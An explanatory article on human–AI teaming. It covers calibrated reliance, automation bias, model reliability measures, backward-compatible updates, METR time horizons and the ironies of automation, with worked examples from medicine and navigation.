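# Human–AI teaming, calibrated reliance and the involvement of users in AI development

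## What human–AI teaming research studies

Human–AI teaming research studies how people and AI systems work together, and why a system that does well in tests can do badly once people use it. Sometimes people don't use it enough. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial that found no rise in heart-failure diagnoses at practices that had the device. The main reason was that too many doctors did not use it consistently, according to *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, a summary from Imperial BRC, the research centre that supported the trial. Sometimes people keep following a system after it has broken down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues,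 2026), physicians and final-year medical students worked with an AI for classifying heart sounds that the researchers made fail step by step. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, although they overrode some of the AI's errors.

The field grew out of human factors, the study of how people work with machines in cockpits, on ships' bridges and in control rooms. It also grew out of research on human teams, which goes back to studies of military crews in the 1950s and 1960s. Many of its questions therefore predate today's AI. For example, a doctor who accepts a wrong AI reading makes much the same mistake as a pilot who leaves a faulty autopilot engaged.

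### Reliability, trust and reliance

Model reliability is how consistently an AI system gives correct outputs under stated conditions. A developer can measure it without users by running the model on cases with known answers. Reliability in use is how consistently the person, the AI and their workplace together reach the right result. It also depends on things the developer's test doesn't measure, such as whether a doctor has a spare minute and what she does when she disagrees with the system. A tool that is right nine times in ten, but that doctors use for only one patient in ten, gives a correct answer for about nine patients in a hundred. Reliability in use can also exceed model reliability, since a mediocre model may do little harm if its user catches its mistakes.

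*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See from the early 2000s, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Researchers still use this definition. Reliance, which is easily confused with trust, is the observable behaviour of following a system's output. Beliefs about the system shape trust, and trust shapes a person's intention to rely on it, but the person can act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system that they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

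In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reports of how far they relied on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = .425). The reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behavior. A trust questionnaire is thus fairly weak evidence of how people will behave, and even weaker evidence of whether they will be right to do so.

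### When advice is right and when it is wrong

Suppose a navigation app tells a driver to leave the motorway at the next exit because of a traffic jam ahead. The advice may be right or wrong, and the driver may or may not follow it.

| | She follows the app | She ignores the app |
|---|---|---|
| The app is right: there is a jam | She misses the jam. | She sits in the jam. This is underreliance. |
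| The app is wrong: the road is clear | She loses twenty minutes on back roads. This is overreliance. | She stays on the motorway and arrives on time. |

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output, and underreliance means rejecting correct AI output. Calibrated reliance, which many researchers call appropriate reliance, means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. This requires two things, which *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes as resistance to bad recommendations and receptivity to good ones. A person can easily have one without the other. For example, a driver who obeys every instruction from a navigation app is receptive to its good recommendations but has no resistance to its bad ones.

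This makes calibrated reliance hard to measure. If the app is right 90 times in 100, the driver who always follows it makes 90 good decisions without judging any of the advice. To learn whether she can tell good advice from bad, a researcher needs enough cases in which the advice is bad. The researcher also needs to know what she would have done alone, because she may have planned to take that exit anyway. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 dealt with this by asking participants for their own decision before showing them the AI's. The evidence has a weakness, though, because 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, often crowd workers recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. Much of what the field knows about reliance comes from people doing unfamiliar tasks with little at stake.

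Professionals make both errors too. Among the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, ten described overreliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. Others described clinicians who dismissed alerts, or who lost trust in a system after seeing it make a mistake, even when it was still performing within the expected range. Lee and See had collected examples of both errors from before modern AI. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

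Lee and See also use the word calibration, but they apply it to trust, which is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. This standard is less demanding, because a driver who correctly believes that her app is right nine times in ten has calibrated trust even if she can't tell whether it is wrong about this exit. She also needs something close to what Lee and See call resolution, the precision with which trust distinguishes levels of capability, so that she doubts the app more where it does worse.

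### Why people misjudge a system

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong. It is one cause of overreliance; another is lacking the knowledge to spot the error. Researchers first described the bias in aviation. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate in medicine comes from an older study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12 cases, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. Experience reduced the drop but did not prevent it. The experimenters had simulated the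 AI, and a tool that errs on 12 of 40 cases may not resemble one that a hospital would buy. More recently, *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* reports smaller effects in the same direction. Misleading advice lowered performance from 51% to 44% in a professional dermatology task and from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts. The tasks and participants differ too much to attribute the difference between these two drops to expertise.

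A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system behaves and where it fails. The driver may have noticed that her app is good on motorways but slow to learn about roadworks in villages. Knowing this lets her rely on the app selectively, when otherwise she could only follow it always or never. People in teams also need mental models of one another. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an American expert committee concerned mainly with military teams, explains that shared mental models let team members anticipate what the others will need and do.

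Situation awareness concerns the present moment. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding it and projecting what comes next. A driver can have an accurate mental model of the app and still lose track of which road she is on. The *Royal Majesty* shows how automation can contribute to this. When a machine does the navigating, the crew on the bridge have less reason to check the ship's position themselves, but they most need to know it when the machine goes wrong.

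Role allocation, called function allocation in older work, means deciding which tasks and decisions go to the person and which to the AI. With a navigation app, for example, the driver steers and picks the destination, and the app picks the route. In supervisory control, an older arrangement from process control, the machine does the routine work while a person sets the goals, watches for trouble and steps in. The National Academies committee also asks where responsibility lies when performance breaks down, a question that is easy to leave until too late.

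### Teams and tools

Researchers on human teams define a team as two or more people who share a common goal, have assigned roles and depend on each other's work. The National Academies committee applied this definition to AI. A soldier may depend heavily on a helmet or a map, but these are tools because they have no role of their own to perform. Several people who each report separately to an officer and get separate orders back are not a team either. Under this definition, an AI system can be a team member if it can work interdependently and with some autonomy. It need not have the same authority or responsibility as the person, and most researchers want the human in charge. Some researchers use a stricter definition. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves the word "team" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, which must also involve some social bonding.

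The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the idea of AI as a teammate. He argues that the term misleads users about what they are getting, and he prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the system serves the person's goals. The committee acknowledged in 2022 that existing AI systems fell well short of being good teammates, but it defended the metaphor as a target for designers and as a way to apply existing knowledge about coordination.

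AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the dispute continues. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) still describes AI's status as a teammate as contested. It takes from earlier work three requirements for interdependence that seem more useful than the label: people working with the machine must be able to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next, and steer it. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) compared the teams in published experiments with the definition and found a poor fit. Applied strictly, the definition would exclude one cluster of these teams because the AI was a simple tool, and two more because the person and the AI had no distinct roles.

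In the reliance experiments described above, an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision, one case at a time. The person and the AI loosely share a goal, but there is little interdependence between them. The findings therefore apply directly to a doctor using a diagnostic aid, but less surely to a crew that shares a long task with an autonomous system.

### Who the users are, and when they can take part

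The word "user" covers people in different positions. A user in the narrow sense acts on a system's output in the course of other work, as a doctor does with a diagnostic aid. An operator runs the system and monitors it continuously, as a pilot does with an autopilot. An overseer must notice when the system goes wrong and stop or override it. The word also covers people affected by a decision, such as patients or loan applicants, who may never interact with the system or know that it exists.

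One person can hold several of these positions at once, often without having agreed to. A doctor who buys an AI aid becomes its overseer by default if nobody else is monitoring it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability, because monitoring tools can reveal a shift across thousands of patients that a doctor seeing one patient at a time, under time pressure, would struggle to notice.

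User involvement means any part future users play in developing a system, from answering questions to sharing decisions. Users can be involved at six points in a system's life, and the example of a tool for detecting heart murmurs shows what they could contribute at each.

- Choosing the problem: doctors can tell the developers whether missed murmurs are really what goes wrong in their surgeries, or whether the trouble is the wait for the scan that follows.
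- Data: they know which patients a set of recordings leaves out. The training data that the heart-sound experiment described to its participants came from people aged 21 or younger, which a doctor with mostly elderly patients would want to hear about.
- Design: they can see where a tool will get in the way, as the stethoscope did in some practices by adding steps to routine care.
- Testing: they can try the tool on their own cases, including some that it gets wrong, so that the developers learn what people do with a wrong answer.
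- Release: they can help to settle who needs training, who may decline to use the tool, and what would lead the hospital to withdraw it.
- Monitoring: once the tool is in service, they can report failures that the developer's own figures miss.

The timing of involvement affects what it can achieve. An objection to the choice of problem is easy to act on before anyone has collected data, and much harder afterwards. Who is consulted also matters, since a project can consult doctors at all six points and never speak to a patient.

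There are three main views of what makes an AI system reliable in use: a better model, a well-designed combination of person and AI, or a development process that involves users. These views are partly compatible, but people who hold them would spend money and effort differently. Researchers can test them by asking five questions. Do people and AI together do better than either alone? Can people learn when to rely on an AI? Can a person and an AI share an understanding of the situation? Who should do which part of the work? Does involving users in development make a system more reliable in use?

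## The view that reliability comes from a better model

The obvious way to reduce an AI system's mistakes is to build a better model. People who take the purely technical view think this is also the best use of money and effort, and some suspect that human review of a good model's answers does more harm than good. They can point to how fast AI is improving, and their oldest evidence comes from psychologists who compared experts with simple formulas.

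### Experts and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of the evidence on whether trained clinicians or statistical rules predict better. Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the case over informally, sometimes with colleagues, as when a psychologist forms the impression that a client may be suicidal. In mechanical prediction, a formal procedure such as an equation turns the same data into an answer, as when the psychologist enters the client's details into a scoring table.

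In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the two methods were similarly accurate or the clinicians did better. When accuracy is similar, the formula still has the advantage because it costs almost nothing to run.

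Part of the explanation is that an equation always gives the same answer to the same data, while a clinician may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. People also seem to be good at collecting information but worse at combining it into one decision. However, an equation can use only what someone has recorded. One that uses a patient's age and diagnosis to predict whether she will return to hospital cannot take into account that her daughter, a nurse, has just moved in with her.

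These studies compared experts with formulas. They did not test experts who see the formula's answer and may overrule it, which is how most AI advice works. Such a reviewer might not improve accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer who overturns half of its wrong answers corrects 5 cases. If she also overturns one in ten of its right answers, she adds 9 errors, and the final score falls to 86. To improve on the model's score, she must overturn wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she overturns right ones. If the model is right on 99 of 100 cases, she must do so at more than 99 times the rate.

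The argument is sound within its limits, but it assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that the model stays as good as it was in testing. A reviewer who catches one missed cancer may be worth having even if she also causes several needless scans. If a fault lowers the model's accuracy to 50%, the reviewer helps as long as she overturns wrong answers more often than right ones. Anyone who takes the technical view therefore needs a way to know how good the model is and to notice when that changes.

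### How engineers make a model reliable

Before training the heart-murmur detection tool, the developer sets aside some of the recordings and tests the finished model on these held-out cases, because a model can do well on its training data by memorising it. All of a patient's recordings must go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model may recognise the patient instead of the murmur.

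Held-out recordings come from the same clinics and equipment as the training data, so the next test uses shifted data, which differ from the training data in ways that will occur in practice. For the murmur tool, these might be recordings from another hospital, a cheaper stethoscope or patients over 70. The developer should report results for each group separately, since the tool can perform well on average but badly on one group.

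Proving that a model is highly reliable takes many test cases. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake, so a perfect score on 300 cases is only moderate evidence that the error rate is below 1%. A developer who wants that assurance for each hospital and each age group needs thousands of cases.

Most models can also attach a probability to each answer. Confidence calibration means making those probabilities match how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are correct. To check this, the developer groups test cases by probability and counts the correct answers in each group. Here are invented figures for 1,000 recordings.

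| Stated confidence | Recordings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 93% |
| 85% | 300 | 76% |
| 75% | 200 | 61% |
| 60% | 100 | 52% |

This model is overconfident. Its average stated confidence is 84.5%, but it is right on only 77.4% of the recordings. The usual fix is to adjust the confidence figures without changing the model, using a fresh set of cases to work out that "85%" should read "76%". The adjustment holds only for patients like those in the fresh set. Even a perfectly calibrated tool can report 77% for every recording, which doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt.

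Once a system's confidence helps predict whether it is right, the developer can have it abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is low. If the murmur tool answers everything, it makes 226 errors in 1,000 recordings. If it answers only the two groups with the highest confidence, it covers 700 recordings and makes 100 errors. Restricting it to the top group cuts the errors to 28 but leaves 600 recordings for someone else, and whether that is worthwhile depends on that person's time and accuracy. Abstention also doesn't prevent the 28 errors that the tool makes with 95% confidence, which a busy doctor is least likely to question.

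After release, the hospital or the developer monitors the tool for drift, a gradual change that makes the old test results obsolete. The patients, the equipment, or the link between a sound and a diagnosis may change. Some signs are visible at once, such as a shift in the mix of incoming recordings or the tool abstaining more often. Accuracy takes longer to check because somebody has to compare a sample of the tool's answers with later scans. The people in charge should agree beforehand how large a drop in accuracy will lead them to retrain the model or switch it off.

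### Where models stand in late 2026

The best-known measure of progress in general-purpose AI comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the nonprofit METR tracks new models. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR's fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success four times in five.

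The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is large. METR gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdo (2025), relaying METR's report on the model in *tdko's Shortform*. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore about five times shorter than the 50% horizon for GPT-5 and about fourteen times shorter for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures do not establish that the gap is widening, because the GPT-5 figures come from an older set of tasks, METR corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026, and it finds the trends at 50% and 80% very similar.

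Few hospitals would accept a tool that fails one time in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Its method does allow a rough guess, because it fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall steadily as the logarithm of task length rises. If GPT-5's curve held at higher success rates, its horizon would be about nine minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%.

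There is good reason to doubt that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming this, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Many 80% horizons fall in or near that range, where a small change in a model's success rate can move its horizon a long way. The half-minute figure therefore illustrates how much a horizon may shrink when more reliability is required, and shouldn't be taken as a measurement.

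The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In an analysis of models released since 2023, METR (2026) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 131 days. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. On that account, the models are becoming more dependable as well as more capable.

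Most of this evidence comes from tasks that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential gains on some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

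Figures from inside the AI companies are similarly mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains are very fast, but an agent that fails more than half the time needs somebody to check its work. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks mislead. He finds that the length of real task the agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. His comparison covers four months at one company, but it concerns the higher level of reliability that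 matters here.

Repeating a question is another way to test consistency. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that, in a test on spreadsheets and reports, its new model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, the model would be right about 91% of the time on a single attempt. A user who sees one correct answer could easily think the model is more dependable than it is.

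None of this refutes the technical view. Models are improving quickly, and any particular weakness probably won't last. But so far, the evidence that models are reliable enough for people to stop checking their work is strongest for short tasks with clear answers.

### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

An update can do harm even when the new model is more accurate. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

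Suppose there are 100 cases, 80 of kind A and 20 of kind B. The old model is right on every A case and wrong on every B case. Its user has noticed this, so she accepts its answers on A and handles B herself, with 90% accuracy. The new model is right on 70 of the A cases and 18 of the B cases, but she still accepts the model's answers on A and handles B herself.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
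| Model alone | 80 | 88 |
| Kind A, where the user accepts its answers | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Kind B, which the user handles herself | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| User and model together | 98 | 88 |

Although the model has gained eight points, the team has lost ten. The improvement on B doesn't help the team because she ignores the model there, and she accepts the model's new errors on A.

She could change her habit, but that helps less than one might expect. If she handles everything herself and is also 90% accurate on A, she gets 90% right. To do better, she has to learn which of the A cases the new model gets wrong. If she did that perfectly, accepting its 88 right answers and handling the other 12 herself, the team would average 98.8%, barely more than with the old model, which was useful because its errors were easy to predict.

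Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with people. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of their work, describes a web game in which crowd workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players earned 4 cents for accepting good advice and lost 16 for accepting bad advice. They could also buy a perfect answer and break even. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average, and players could make money only by learning where it failed, for instance on blue squares.

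Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players' scores improved if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If it did, they scored less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn its weaknesses. Their performance then stabilized, which suggests that much of the damage is temporary if people get quick feedback. The players found out at once whether an answer was right, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a patient came back, and may never connect the outcome with the update.

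The researchers also proposed a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. In the worked example, this is 70/80, or 0.875. A score of 1 means the new model makes no new errors. Ordinary retraining can produce a low score. In one test, the researchers trained a simple model on 200 examples to predict deaths in hospital, then trained a replacement on 5,000. The replacement was clearly better overall, but its compatibility score was only 0.40, so it got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right.

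### The technical reply

The engineers' answer is to make compatibility part of the training. A model learns by reducing a loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty that applies only to cases the old model got right:

new loss = ordinary loss + w × (ordinary loss on cases the old model got right)

With the weight w at zero, this is ordinary training. With w at 1, a mistake on a case that the old model got right counts double. The researchers tried a range of weights on predictions of reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. They could make an update considerably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility brought larger losses. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but this tended to push it towards the old model's mistakes as well.

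In the worked example, a fully compatible update with the same overall accuracy would be right on all 80 A cases and 8 of the B cases. The user would still get 98 if she kept her old habit, and 98.8 if she learned which B cases the new model can handle. The best possible result is the same as with the incompatible update, but she no longer risks falling to 88 while she learns.

A developer with many users faces a further difficulty because different users trust a system on different kinds of case. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user. In one set of results for six groups of simulated users, the effect of one version of the personalised penalty on the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy ranged from a 21% loss to a 72% gain.

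This reply seems to answer the original objection fairly well for a classifier that sorts cases into a few categories, but it is harder to apply to language models. The compatibility score requires questions with known answers, and much of what people ask of a language model has none. The score also treats each case as one that the model consistently gets right or consistently gets wrong. When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Bansal and colleagues had found that people learn a system's weaknesses more easily when its errors are not random, so users have little to learn from the tasks with mixed results.

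Updates also come quickly. METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025 and four of the model's successors by the following April. A doctor who needs a year to learn where a system fails, like the one in the example, would have been relying on outdated knowledge most of the time.

### Training a model to be a good teammate

The same researchers went on to ask whether developers should aim for the most accurate model in the first place. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a user who either accepts a recommendation or solves the case herself. A correct decision is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs m points. Solving the case herself costs an extra e points in time and effort, and she is right with probability a. If she is rational and the model's stated confidence is accurate, she should accept whenever that confidence is at least

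a − e / (1 + m)

Suppose she never makes a mistake (a = 1), her effort takes half a point off the score, and an error takes off one point. The threshold is then 1 − 0.5/2, or 75%. If an error takes off five points, the threshold rises to about 92%, and she handles more cases herself.

Below the threshold, the model's accuracy makes no difference because she ignores its answer. A developer can therefore give up some accuracy on those cases to get more answers that are both correct and confident enough for her to accept. On a dataset of hospital deaths, a simple model trained this way lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, while the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760.

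The theoretical point is convincing, but the practical evidence for this method is weak. The expected score rises when a model becomes more confident in a correct answer, even if the user would have accepted that answer anyway. Bansal and colleagues also calculated the score from the decisions that would actually result, and it fell in all eight comparisons, which covered two types of model on each of the four real datasets. The experiments used equations that always followed the threshold in place of human participants. The researchers warn that trusting every confident answer would be dangerous in practice, because a model can fail unexpectedly when conditions change.

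Adding an accurate model can lower the expected performance of the person using it. On a credit-risk dataset, the most accurate simple model was right 73% of the time, but the team's expected score with it was 0.487, against 0.5 for the person working alone. When the researchers instead trained the model to improve the team's score, its predictions became uncertain in every case, which left all the decisions to the person.

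A developer who wants to use this method on a real product has to estimate how accurate the users are, what their time is worth and when they will accept advice. Testing the model alone can't provide those numbers, so somebody has to watch people using it.

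## The view that reliability belongs to the person and the AI together

Human-factors researchers hold that the person and the machine should be designed and tested as one system, because changing the machine also changes what the person practises, notices and decides. The idea developed in control rooms and cockpits, where engineers had expected better machines to make operators less important.

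### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can worsen the problems with its human operators. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators, who usually have to watch the automatic system and take over when it can't control the process.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it doesn't maintain. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. She also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and she starts without an understanding of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came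 in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that understanding, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

Bainbridge also cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Alarms can automate this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. A deeper difficulty is that if a plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she has no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge called checking such decisions an impossible task, and a doctor who checks a model more accurate than herself is in much the same position.

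Some of Bainbridge's remedies cost little. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. If people have to check a computer's decisions, it should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Training operators costs more, and the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most of it.

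*Ironies of Automation* argues from examples and other people's studies, but later experiments support parts of its argument. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which people monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Those who took the monitoring back from the automation for ten minutes detected failures substantially better afterwards. Other experiments suggest that boredom is only part of the problem. People caught almost all of the automation's failures when monitoring it was their only task, but fewer when they had other work. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern.

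Automation can do more good than harm despite the ironies. Suppose a plant has 100 emergencies a year and its operators handle 95 of them. Automation cuts the emergencies to 10, but the operators, now out of practice, handle only 7. Failures still fall from 5 to 3. If the operators handled only 4, there would be 6 failures, one more than before automation. Both cases avoid 90 emergencies, so an engineer who counts only those can't tell whether failures rose or fell.

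### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field four terms for these problems. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it will affect people's performance. Leaving the operator with whatever tasks the designer couldn't automate, as Bainbridge described, is abuse in this sense.

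Abuse is the most useful of these terms because it describes a problem that can cause the other two. An accident report may blame a pilot for relying too much on the autopilot, even though a decision made years earlier by someone who never flew the aircraft had made that error likely.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because the designer set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000. The alarm always catches it, but also goes off in 5% of the hours when nothing is wrong. In 1,000 hours there will be one real alarm and about 50 false ones, so an operator who ignores every alarm will be right about 50 times out of 51. If a less sensitive setting missed one fault in ten but cut the false alarms to 0.5% of hours, about 15% of alarms would be real. The alarm would detect fewer faults at this setting, but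 operators might respond to it.

### Trust as a guide to reliance

People rarely have both the full understanding and the time they would need to work out when to rely on complex automation. According to Lee and See, they use trust instead, much as a manager who can't watch every employee has to trust some of them.

People also weigh trust against confidence in their own ability. Operators who are confident in themselves and doubt the automation tend to take manual control, while those with the opposite attitudes tend to leave the automation on. In one study of a navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. People can therefore differ in how much they use the same product, even when its accuracy is the same.

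Lee and See use calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between trust and capability. For example, a driver who expects her navigation app to be right nine times in ten overtrusts it if it is right only six times in ten.

Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes. Suppose the app is right 95% of the time on motorways, 75% in towns and 55% in villages, and she makes equal numbers of each kind of trip. If she expects 80%, 75% and 70%, her average is right, but her trust varies by only 10 points while the app's capability varies by 40. She will trust the app too little on motorways and too much in villages.

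Trust is specific when it attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. A driver whose trust has functional specificity can trust the app's directions while doubting its arrival times. If her trust also has temporal specificity, it drops when the phone loses its signal and recovers when the signal returns. People can be quite good at functional specificity. In experiments with simulated industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

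People also trust systems for different reasons. Lee and See distinguish performance, process and purpose, or roughly what the system does, how it does it and why somebody built it. For the doctor with the heart-murmur tool, performance is the tool's record on her patients so far. Its process might be to compare the timing of sounds within each heartbeat, which would lead her to expect it to be less reliable when a patient's heartbeat is irregular. Its purpose might be to screen children, in which case she should hesitate to use it on a man of 80, however good its record.

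Trust based only on a tool's performance is fragile, because one surprising error undermines it. It is also slow to adjust, because the doctor must see the tool fail on elderly patients before she learns to doubt it there. If she had known the tool's purpose, she would have expected the problem. People also use what they know about a tool's performance, method or purpose to infer the others, for instance by assuming that a tool with a good record must use a sensible method.

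The studies in Lee and See's review show that trust depends on more than accuracy. A system's worst behaviour affects trust most, and a bad start depresses it even after the system improves, possibly because people switch off a system they distrust and so never see it do better. Predictability matters as much as the size of an error, since a small fault with erratic effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one. Estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60% to 90%, so no single threshold suits every product.

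In one condition of an experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low, so a trusting disposition is not necessarily a weakness. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this still needs to be investigated.

Lee and See mainly advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of more trust. A system can easily gain trust it doesn't deserve. For example, pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A better display would show how the system has performed in different situations, reveal intermediate results and explain what the designers built it for. Experiments are needed to test whether such measures improve reliance in practice.

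Lee and See also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice, if people can understand it well enough to know when to rely on it. Few people who take the purely technical view would accept this. Lee and See left open how often it is true, and the answer may have changed as the gap between simple and complex systems has grown. Lee returned to the subject in *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023), which reviewed newer research with increasingly capable automation in mind.

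### What makes a machine a team player

Joint work needs more than displays that help people trust appropriately. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) called for observability and directability from the start of the design. Observability lets users see what the machine is doing and will do next, and directability lets them redirect it smoothly when they need to step in.

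Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, started from how people coordinate and proposed four requirements. People working together must agree, often without saying so, to coordinate and to signal if they are dropping out. They must be able to predict one another's actions. They must be able to influence one another as conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and keep repairing. Drivers on a motorway do all this with strangers. A driver rushing somebody to hospital may turn on her hazard lights to warn other drivers not to expect normal behaviour from her.

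Automation often fails to give such signals. If ice built up on one wing, a good human copilot would mention that the aircraft was getting harder to hold level. An autopilot can compensate without the crew noticing, until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then take over late and unprepared. Bainbridge warned about this kind of hidden fault. The usual solution is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that it tends to go off too early or too late.

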